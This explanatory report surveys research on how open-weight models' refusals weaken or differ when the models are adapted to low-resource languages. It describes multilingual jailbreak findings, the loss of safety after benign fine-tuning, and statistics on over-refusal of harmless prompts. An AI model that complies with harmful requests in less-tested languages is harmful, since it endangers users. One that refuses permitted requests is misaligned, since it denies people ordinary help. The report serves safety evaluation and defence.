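# Loss of safety behavior when open models are fine-tuned for low-resource languages

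## How is an open model taught a new language, and where do its refusals come from?

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. The organisation that trained and released it (the upstream developer) usually also trains it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help poisoning someone. Universities, start-ups and government projects in many countries train these models further on local languages. The upstream developer's safety test results no longer apply to the resulting derivative models. The further training can weaken the refusals, which were already weak in many of these languages.

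Local teams adapt models because existing ones serve their users badly. In Malawi, fewer than 4% of people speak English, and language models still handle Chichewa, an everyday language there, poorly (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026, *BYOL*). A model stored on a local disk also works without internet access. This matters for the Tajik chatbot described in *Soro* (Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2026), which is being tested in 100 schools and has a version small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card.

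### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training models, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes, based on the number of Wikipedia pages in each language, as a measure of unlabelled text, and the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues. This is still the usual scale for comparing languages' resources.

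| Class | What exists | Example languages | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no text | Warlpiri, Dahalo | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Greenlandic | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
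| 4 | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Korean, Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Researchers revised the scale in 2022, but class 5 still held only seven languages. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) found that at least three in four class 0 languages had nothing on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. Zamir and colleagues argue that the classes predate modern language models, and they instead classify languages by the number of words in a large cleaned web crawl. They judge that a language with up to 5 million words there has too little text for a model to learn it directly, so the practical route is machine translation into English and back. They consider a language with between 5 million and 2 billion words low-resource but teachable. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's category.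 For example, Icelandic has a strong web presence, while Saraiki, with millions of speakers, does not.

Low-resource languages that can be taught to a model typically have some plain text but very few example conversations. This imbalance shapes how teams adapt models and directly affects the models' refusals.

### From raw text to a model that refuses

Every chat model begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from an enormous body of text. Apertus, a fully open model from Swiss public institutions, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. This stage produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, as a web page might.

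Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, and *Apertus* (2025) describes the standard two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, also known as instruction tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers and learns the format of a conversation. An alignment stage then changes which of several possible answers the model is most likely to give. One common technique, direct preference optimisation, takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Developers now often add further stages. The 2026 successor, Apertus 1.5, also went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the smaller of its two models had a final round of training on a published charter of values.

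A model can learn to refuse during instruction tuning, where some prompts are harmful requests and the paired answers decline them, and again during alignment, where declining is the preferred answer. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) list about 3.7 million text examples in their instruction-tuning mix, of which only 13,765 (0.4%) come from the dedicated safety set. The original answers in that set included refusals of some harmless prompts and occasional help with dangerous ones, so the team generated new answers with one model and checked them with another.

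*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compares the first Apertus model with 8 billion parameters before post-training (the base model) and after it (the chat model). On multilingual prompts designed to provoke harmful output, the failure rate was 12.2% for the base model and 0.7% for the chat model. On a set of toxicity prompts, the scores were 45.9 and 4.7. The chat model did worse on a third set, giving harmful answers to 10.5% of prompts, compared with 3.1% for the base model. The base model is also recorded as refusing 44.3% of harmless prompts, although nobody trained it to refuse. It probably often produced no real answer, which the automated judge classified as a refusal. The paper's table marks these base-model figures apart from the rest.

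Most safety training happens in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, attributes this to the methods' need for large annotated datasets, benchmarks and human feedback, which most languages lack. Any refusals that a local team inherits therefore come mainly from English examples.

### Three routes to a local-language model

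Developers of open models commonly publish both a base model and a chat model. A fine-tuning team's choice between them largely determines which safety problem it will have.

**Continued pretraining of the base model.** The more thorough method is to continue pretraining the base model on plain text in the new language, then redo the instruction tuning. SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, is a well-known example. For Soro, a smaller project, Liashkov and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 base models with 12 and 27 billion parameters on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik from web pages, documents, school textbooks and machine-translated English lessons. This took under two days on eight processors. They then used a commercial model to write 40,000 Tajik examples in the style of a schoolteacher, asked native speakers to check several hundred, and trained on the set for less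 than a day on one processor. After a final merging step, the smaller model averaged 58.2% on Tajik multiple-choice tests, compared with 50.4% for Google's own chat version.

A model trained this way does not inherit the upstream developer's refusals. The base model has had little or no safety training and plain text does not supply it, so the local team must train the model to refuse. Liashkov and colleagues describe their examples as teacher-style answers on mathematics, science, history and culture, which will not teach refusals. A team also cannot simply translate an English safety dataset, because well-aligned models tend to refuse to translate harmful prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues had to design their whole method around this obstacle. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports the expected weakness in AfriqueQwen, a version of Qwen for African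 languages. AfriqueQwen often answered harmful instructions directly even in English, and did so more than the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models it was compared with, though the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Soro has a filter that screens its output for sexual content, self-harm and hate. A filter of this kind is separate from the model's weights, so a copy of the model on a rural school's computer has that protection only if someone also installs the filter there.

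**Fine-tuning the finished chat model.** The quicker method is to train the chat model on a modest number of examples in the local language. The chat model has already learned to refuse harmful requests, but it may lose that behavior during this training.

Teams with little money usually fine-tune with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns). Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the adapted layer uses W + BA. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 32, the team trains 262,144 numbers for that layer instead of 16.8 million, or about 1.6%. LoRA also works for continued pretraining, and Soro's developers used it at both stages. They set r to 128 or 64 to teach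 the model Tajik and 32 to teach it to converse, reasoning that new knowledge needs a larger change to the weights than a new style.

Fine-tuning can change whether a model refuses even when the original weights are frozen, because the model computes with the sum of those weights and BA, and a small BA can be enough. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) applied LoRA to six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, small enough for a local team to afford to train and to fit on a phone or a cheap computer. The researchers used 1,000 examples that they had checked for safety-related content, prepared them in nine languages, and trained a separate copy of each model on each language. They then measured the compliance rate, the share of harmful test prompts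 that a model answers instead of refusing. It rose sharply in some models and fell in others.

**Merging.** The last route combines finished models by arithmetic on their weights. Write P for the original base model, C for the upstream developer's chat model, and E for a language expert, which a local team has made from P by continued pretraining and instruction tuning. The merged model M that Zamir and colleagues use for Chichewa and Māori is then

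M = P + α(C − P) + β(E − P)

The first bracket contains everything the upstream developer's post-training changed, including refusals. The second contains everything the local team's training changed, and α and β set how much of each is added. The sum makes sense only because C and E descend from the same base model, so their weights correspond. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) uses no local conversations. It merges a chat model with base models trained on Basque, Catalan, Galician or Spanish text, and the merged model follows instructions in the new language. This saves considerable work for a community that has plain text but no example conversations.

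Merging brings in some of the upstream model's refusals, but dilutes them to a degree that depends on the mix, which teams choose for other reasons. Liashkov and colleagues tried shares of the original Gemma chat model from 5% to 90% and settled on 20% because it gave the best accuracy on Tajik tests. There is no reason to expect the best mix for exam questions to also be the best for refusals. Zamir and colleagues write that merging preserves the original model's safety behaviour, but the 12 benchmarks behind their headline gains cover knowledge, reasoning, reading and translation, and none measures refusals.

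### What a model can do with a harmful prompt

To find out what has happened to the refusals, a team sends the model harmful test prompts and sorts the replies into four categories: refusals, harmful answers, safe answers and incoherent replies. A harmful answer supplies the harmful content requested. A safe answer engages with the prompt without providing anything dangerous, for instance by explaining why a rumour about an election is false. An incoherent reply is off topic, garbled or in the wrong language.

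A study that counts only harmful answers will score incoherent ones as safe, and this problem is greatest in low-resource languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet et al., 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of the replies, with separate scores for harmfulness, helpfulness and whether the model had understood the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 34% of the English prompts and 11% of the Yoruba ones, but the lower Yoruba rate did not come from refusals. It refused 21% of the English prompts and none of the Yoruba ones, of which it understood only 8%, and some of its replies just repeated the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had a low harm rate in Yoruba, 6%, but it understood 92% of the prompts and refused 55%.

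If Llama learnt good Yoruba, it could well give more harmful answers without losing any refusals, since it had none in Yoruba. Hawkins and colleagues raise a similar possibility for their own results. Compliance usually started lower in non-English languages than in English, so part of a later rise might reflect better command of the language. Comparing harm rates before and after fine-tuning cannot distinguish lost refusals from better comprehension unless someone also records comprehension.

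Comprehension is hard to score. The annotators in the Nigerian study recorded GPT-4o Mini as understanding only 50% of the English prompts, which is implausibly low for that model. It refused 47%, so the annotators may have marked many plain refusals as failures to understand. The problem also affects speech systems. *RedVox* (2026), which tested eight of them, has a separate category for replies that are "safe by accident", and 9.9% of the safest system's replies fell into it.

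The test should also include harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would have a compliance rate of zero but be useless in a classroom. *XSTest* (2023) used 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts. The Llama 2 models refused all 200 unsafe prompts, but they also refused more of the safe ones than any other model in the comparison. Neuwinger and colleagues made harmless versions of harmful prompts by replacing the dangerous terms with innocent ones and keeping the rest of the wording. Across 60 languages, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B each gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the translated harmful prompts, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless versions and Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5%.

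This refusal of harmless requests, or over-refusal, matters for adapted models because language training can make a model refuse more as well as comply more. Without harmless prompts in the test, a model that had become useless would look safer. However, when safety experts fluent in the languages reviewed a sample of the twins, they agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of what Neuwinger and colleagues count as over-refusal was probably sensible.

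## How well do models refuse in low-resource languages before any fine-tuning?

To know what fine-tuning changed, a team has to know how the model behaved in the local language beforehand. Most chat models already refuse less reliably in low-resource languages than in English, but the gap varies widely between models, and some refuse least reliably in English.

### The first measurements

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach sent harmful requests to GPT-4. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that under 1% got past the model's safeguards in English, compared with 79% in low-resource languages. Lemofouet and colleagues note that the rate stayed below 15% in high-resource languages.

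*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. Models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in response to prompts in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. This happened even when the prompt contained nothing meant to trick the model, so the gap also affects people who are just writing in their own language.

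Some later figures are much lower. One model tested in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but 35 unsafe answers to the same prompts in five other languages (9.3% of 375). The paper suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training explain the fall from 79%. That is plausible, but the two studies used different models, prompts and ways of counting. There were only five to eight unsafe answers per language, too few to rank the languages.

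### Ten models in 79 languages

In October 2026, Migone (2026) published a much wider comparison, *Global Security Blind Spots*, which tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (Welo Data, 2025), a company's account of what appears to be the same project, describes machine-translated prompts, human checks on a sample, an automated grader and about 210,000 model replies.

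Of the prompts a model answers safely in English, Migone measures the share that it answers unsafely in another language. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 prompts safely in English, and 24 of those 80 unsafely in Lao, its failure rate is 30%. Across the ten models, the mean rate ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

This keeps prompts that the model already answered unsafely in English from inflating the result, but it also leaves out any improvement on those prompts in the other language. If the model refused all 20 of the excluded prompts in Lao, the rate would still be 30%, even though total unsafe replies would have risen only from 20 to 24. The study therefore shows that a safe reply in English is a poor guide to the reply in another language, but it doesn't establish how much less safe the models are overall.

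Poor translation makes languages harder to compare. Unsafe replies were concentrated in certain language families, mostly the same ones for every model, but translation quality also varied by family. A garbled prompt may have lost the words that would have triggered a refusal. It may also have become harmless, in which case a helpful reply does no damage, but a grader working from the English original could still mark it unsafe. The similar ranking of families across models may therefore reflect the translation software as much as the models. Where models differed in which families were worst, the differences are more trustworthy, and Migone found that they remained under every statistical control.

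The ranking of the models is unstable too. Nine of the ten changed places when Migone switched between three ways of conditioning on English safety, although every reply stayed the same. This can happen because a model that refuses only blatant requests in English may then be scored only on blatant requests in the other language, which are easier to refuse. A more careful model is also scored on subtle requests, so it can look worse. A team choosing a model to adapt should not rely much on such a ranking.

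### Models that do worse in English

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on MultiJail. Most of the models were run at several sampling settings, which control how random the replies are, giving 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 3,150 prompts ten times, for a total of 1.9 million replies.

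A raw failure rate mixes several causes. To separate them, the researchers borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it distinguishes a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the model takes the place of the student, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. The statistical model has four main parts:

- θ is how safe the model is in general.
- β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
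- γ is how much harder the language makes all prompts.
- τ is how much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ predict.

In simplified form,

P(safe reply) = σ(θ − β − γ − τ)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If θ − β is 2, the model replies safely in English 88% of the time. A language with a γ of 1 lowers that to 73%, and a τ of 1 for the particular prompt lowers it further to 50%. The full version adds an adjustment for models that are unusually strong or weak in one language, and a weight for how sharply each prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

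The share of prompts with a large τ was highest in Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%), compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. Prompts about physical crimes such as theft had higher τ values than prompts about discrimination.

More surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Many configurations are the same model at different settings, so they aren't independent cases. With one setting per model, English was worst for six of 16 models. The DeepSeek configurations failed on only about 3% of prompts overall, so their differences between languages could only be small. The difference was large for Grok, which gave harmful replies to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones.

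Llama seemed safer in Yoruba only because it failed to understand the prompts. Zhang and colleagues checked whether this also explained Grok's apparent safety in Bengali, and found signs of incomprehension in just 2.2% of Grok's replies. After they corrected for this, Grok's failure rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in the low-resource languages.

The reversal also appeared on a second set of prompts, XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. These included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations than on the first set, so which models do worse in English depends partly on the prompts. The researchers have no explanation for the reversal.

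They also had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate 945 translated prompts. The speakers found problems in 11%, including one where "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. This is compatible with Migone's result, because most of the MultiJail translations are usable, while machine translation into 78 low-resource languages fails more often. Even a good translation can fail to convey the meaning. The speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ and judged that 12 had a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI.

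Replies in low-resource languages were also less consistent, with more prompts drawing a refusal on some attempts and a harmful answer on others. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 18–28% of prompts change outcome when only the sampling setting and random seed change. Some of the failures in Migone's study may be due to this chance variation. A team that collects one reply per prompt before and after training could also mistake it for an effect of the training.

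### Looking inside the model

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, examines hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. The researchers used open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, about the size many local teams adapt. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then rewrote them to fit local life.

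The method starts by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result, r_en, is the English refusal direction. The same subtraction in another language gives a second direction, r_L. The retained component measures how far the second runs along the first:

retained component = 100 × (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

A score of 100% means that harmfulness shifts the hidden state along the English direction as much in the other language as in English. A score of zero means no shift along it, and a negative score means a shift the opposite way. These are the scores for the literal translations at layer 16:

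| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Only Llama in Swahili exceeds 10%, and native speakers also judged its Swahili refusals relatively good. The localised prompts gave similar scores.

A low score means the signal separating harmful from harmless prompts in English is mostly missing in the other language. It does not show that the model will give a harmful answer. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not alter the hidden states to see whether the replies changed. A model that cannot process a prompt could also score near zero. There were signs of this in Amharic, which the models split into many small fragments and sometimes answered in corrupted script. In principle, a model might also refuse through a different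 internal signal in each language.

Oppong and colleagues therefore also calculated how likely the models were to produce a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent, and found an average probability of about 1%. The results by language do not closely match the hidden-state scores. Hausa had scores near zero but the highest refusal probability, at 3.6%, while Swahili had 0.2%. Because these figures are averages over several models, Llama could be better at refusing in Swahili than they suggest. They also exclude refusals that were worded differently or written in the wrong language. The most direct evidence is a single example in which Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent Swahili, so incomprehension cannot explain every failure.

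*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that languages share a refusal direction, but its claim covers only languages in which a model already refuses reliably. It excludes Yoruba for Llama and Qwen because they don't refuse reliably in it, so this claim and the later result above could both be true. Researchers still disagree about how well models recognise harm in low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) argues that models recognise harm but fail to act on it, while *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) argues that the recognition itself is weaker.

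### Few tests cover African languages

Most African languages have no refusal baseline. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, selected from about 1,500 records, and name only three benchmarks for African languages among them. LSR measures the loss of refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. UbuntuGuard tests safety against written policies, and Uhura is mainly about truthfulness. The review covers only English-language publications from major databases, so it may have missed local work.

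Later work includes the Nigerian study by Anyanwu and colleagues and *AfriGuard* (2026), a set of safety tests. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts African languages into four levels of readiness for future benchmarks.

Most existing tests are also translated from English prompts, so they miss harms that their English-speaking writers never considered. For example, one study in the review documented a model recommending toxic local products as safe in Hausa.

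### What holds across models and what does not

Two studies found that Llama 3.1 8B seldom or never refuses in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues translated the model's replies to 572 harmful prompts back into English, ran them through an automated classifier and recorded a compliance rate of 82.9%. Anyanwu and colleagues used different prompts and human scorers, and found a harm rate of 11%. Part of the difference probably comes from incoherent replies that the classifier counted as compliance.

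A model that does well in several languages may still do badly in another. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two open-weight chat models in English and 11 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in every language, but it also refused 13.0–23.7% of safe prompts outside English, compared with 6.4% in English. These figures suggest overcaution, but Wang and colleagues recorded a compliance rate of 74.9% for the same model in Yoruba, which has far less data than Turkish.

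Larger and commercial models vary as well. In the Nigerian study, GPT-4o Mini gave harmful answers to 18% of English prompts and 41% of Yoruba ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved much the same in both languages. Aya 101, a multilingual model, had a harm rate 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo, Gemma and both Apertus models gave harmful answers 2.4 to 4.4 times as often to translated prompts as to the English originals, whereas Llama was most vulnerable in English.

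A safety gap between English and other languages is not inevitable. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested models in English and three other languages, and two of the best recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect safety scores in all four. Llama 3 8B, which is small enough for a local team to adapt, scored 0.61 in English and 0.53 across all four, which implies an average of about 0.50 in the other three. Four languages are too few to show how models behave in low-resource languages in general.

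Across all these studies, a model's English refusal rate poorly predicts its refusal rate in a low-resource language. Small open-weight models often refuse very little in languages they barely understand. The size of the gap between the two rates, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model, the language and the prompts. A team therefore can't use a published average as its baseline and needs to test the exact model it plans to train, in the language its users will write in.

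## Does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data often weakens its refusals. The loss ranges from nothing to tens of percentage points, and some models become safer. Almost all of the evidence is in English, though the nine-language experiment by Hawkins and colleagues is an exception.

### The first experiments

The concern goes back to *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through a paid service. Their training data included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers.

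To test the models, the researchers assembled 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit in their usage policies. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5, so it leaves out milder failures. These are the rates before training and after one epoch, which is one pass through the data:

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
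|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Llama gave one fully harmful answer before training on Alpaca and 53 after. The starting rates differ slightly between datasets because each dataset has its own system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message). The researchers used the same system prompt before and after training, so it can't explain the rise.

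Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the most weakened, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered these topics less thoroughly, but they did not have the data to check.

Training settings also changed the size of the loss. The Llama results in the table come from Meta's official recipe. A higher learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally raised the harmfulness rate further. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell with more passes through the Alpaca data, from 31.8% after one pass to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues think overtrained models probably get worse at answering harmful requests, as they do at other things.

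### How much the results vary between runs

A single before-and-after comparison can mislead because chance affects both the training and the test. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements such as the order of the examples. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

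The share rose substantially in every case, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, it was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Results from repeated tests of the same model also varied more after fine-tuning than before. If a team tries two training methods once each, one could easily look better only because of its seed.

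Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the download links in their paper lead to the base versions, so it is unclear which they fine-tuned. If they used the base versions, part of the rise comes from the models learning to answer questions at all, not from lost refusals.

They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and it became less harmful. Two years earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo had become more harmful when fine-tuned through OpenAI. The GPT-4o-mini training log mentioned a safety evaluation, so the researchers infer that OpenAI had added safeguards. A local deployer that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computer has no such safeguards unless it sets them up.

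### Two studies of school mathematics

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) used LoRA to train two chat models on GSM8K, a public set of several thousand school math word problems, and then tested them on three sets of harmful prompts. Gemma-2-2B gave harmful answers to 39–46% of the prompts, depending on the set, and Llama-3.1-8B to 34–39%. Llama's rates were almost the same, at 33–39.5%, when it was trained on medical questions or general instructions instead.

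The paper doesn't list rates for the models before fine-tuning alongside these figures. In a separate run, for which it doesn't name the training data, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful-answer rate of 7% before fine-tuning. If that is a fair baseline, fine-tuning on mathematics made harmful answers about five times as common. Asif and Amiri were testing a repair method against ordinary LoRA, so they had no particular reason to look for LoRA settings that weaken refusals less.

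A second team trained the same Llama model on the same problems, also with LoRA, and found almost no loss. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that earlier studies chose their training settings arbitrarily. They tried several settings and kept the version that scored best on the task, as a practical team would. They then put 1,840 harmful prompts to each model, and Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, labelled the replies. These are the results for GSM8K:

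| Model | Maths accuracy, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.7% → 35.8% | 9.4% → 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.4% → 76.8% | 6.8% → 7.0% |

Across all the verifiable tasks, only the smallest Llama became more harmful on average. The two models with 8 billion parameters were about as harmful as before, and Qwen3-4B, which started out much more harmful than the others, became less so.

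For the same model and dataset, the rate after training was 6.9% in one study and at least 34% in the other. The studies used different prompts and judges, which could explain some of the gap. But the rates before training were close, at 5.1% and 7%, which makes it less likely that one set of prompts was much harder. Differences in training settings are a more likely explanation, although neither team ran the other's setup.

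A small change can look like a gain or a loss in safety depending on the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined four prompt collections. After the mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than the original on one collection and less safe on another. A two-point change on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning made a model safer or less safe.

### Models that people have actually published

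Laboratory experiments may not resemble what developers release. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested derivative models from Hugging Face, eight from Llama-3.2-1B and four from Qwen3-1.7B, and compared each with the chat model of its family. They used 15 public benchmarks that cover harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless prompts, and general knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the average change in points, with a minus sign where the derivatives did worse:

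| Measure | Llama-3.2-1B derivatives | Qwen3-1.7B derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Safety on cyber misuse | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Willingness to answer harmless prompts | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| General ability | −9.5 | −9.2 |

Han and Takahashi conclude that the damage is systematic but "not a uniform safety collapse". The Llama derivatives became somewhat less safe. The Qwen derivatives did not on average, but all four of them refused more harmless prompts than the original model. A school or clinic might notice those refusals more than a loss of safety.

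Individual models' scores on harmful requests varied far more than the averages suggest, from a loss of 17.5 points to a gain of 18.5. The model with the largest gain, a version of Qwen trained to call software functions, also did 29.7 points worse on harmless prompts, so it was probably refusing more prompts of all kinds. Vikhr-Instruct, a Llama derivative for Russian speakers, gained 6.2 points on harmful requests with almost no increase in over-refusal. It is only one model, but it shows that adapting a model to a language does not always make it less safe on standard tests.

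The averages come from a small and unusual group of models. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented ones and deliberately included some that were unsafe. The model with the 17.5-point loss is Llama's base model, which never had the chat model's safety training. Without it, the average Llama loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1.

The safety score may also be insensitive. A Llama derivative whose makers tried to remove its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the original model, and a Qwen derivative trained on harmful data scored only 2.7 points below its original. A small drop in this score is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its safety behavior.

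Results for medical models are similarly mixed. According to *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was consistently safer than the general model it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Overall, medical training did not significantly improve safety.

### Are harsh training or falling quality to blame?

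Aggressive training explains only part of these losses. Qi and colleagues found that more aggressive settings did more damage, and the team that chose its settings for accuracy found some of the smallest losses. But Llama 2 refused fewer harmful requests even after fine-tuning with its own developer's recommended settings.

The length of training also affects how often a model gives harmful answers. In runs by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, these answers generally became more common during the first two epochs and then declined, so a team that stops after one epoch to save money could end up with a model near its least safe point. But longer training doesn't reliably fix this. In runs by Fraser and colleagues, the rate of harmful answers stayed at its raised level or kept climbing through five epochs.

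Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the training process weakens safety regardless of the data. They had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on those answers in the same way as before. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than at the start. This suggests that most of the damage comes from the content or style of the new answers, and little from LoRA training itself. The result would mean less if the starting model was a base model, since training it on its own text would do little to make it start answering harmful requests.

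In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of harmless examples also affects how much refusals weaken, although ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage in their tests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that ordinary data weakened refusals much more. In its experiments, which updated all of a model's weights, careful selection of harmless examples reduced the damage, but even the least damaging selections left models answering more than half of the harmful prompts.

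The models in Asif and Amiri's study did well in the subjects they were taught, which is partial evidence against the other common objection, that fine-tuning makes models worse at everything, including refusing. Llama solved 81% of the mathematics problems after the mathematics training and answered 79% of the medical questions correctly after the medical training, yet both versions gave harmful answers to 33–39% of the harmful prompts. The evidence is only partial because Asif and Amiri tested each version's skill only in its own subject and gave no scores from before the training.

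The public derivatives also suggest that a loss of general ability isn't enough to destroy refusals. General ability fell by about nine points in both families, but only the Llama family lost safety on harmful requests. A local team therefore can't use good scores on school exams, or on any other test of ability, as evidence that the refusals are intact.

If fine-tuning also makes a model's answers worse, its loss of safety can look larger than it is. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, and its apparent rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. When they read the replies, they found that the model had learnt to answer almost everything with a single letter, even requests for dangerous instructions. The safety classifier Llama Guard had labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

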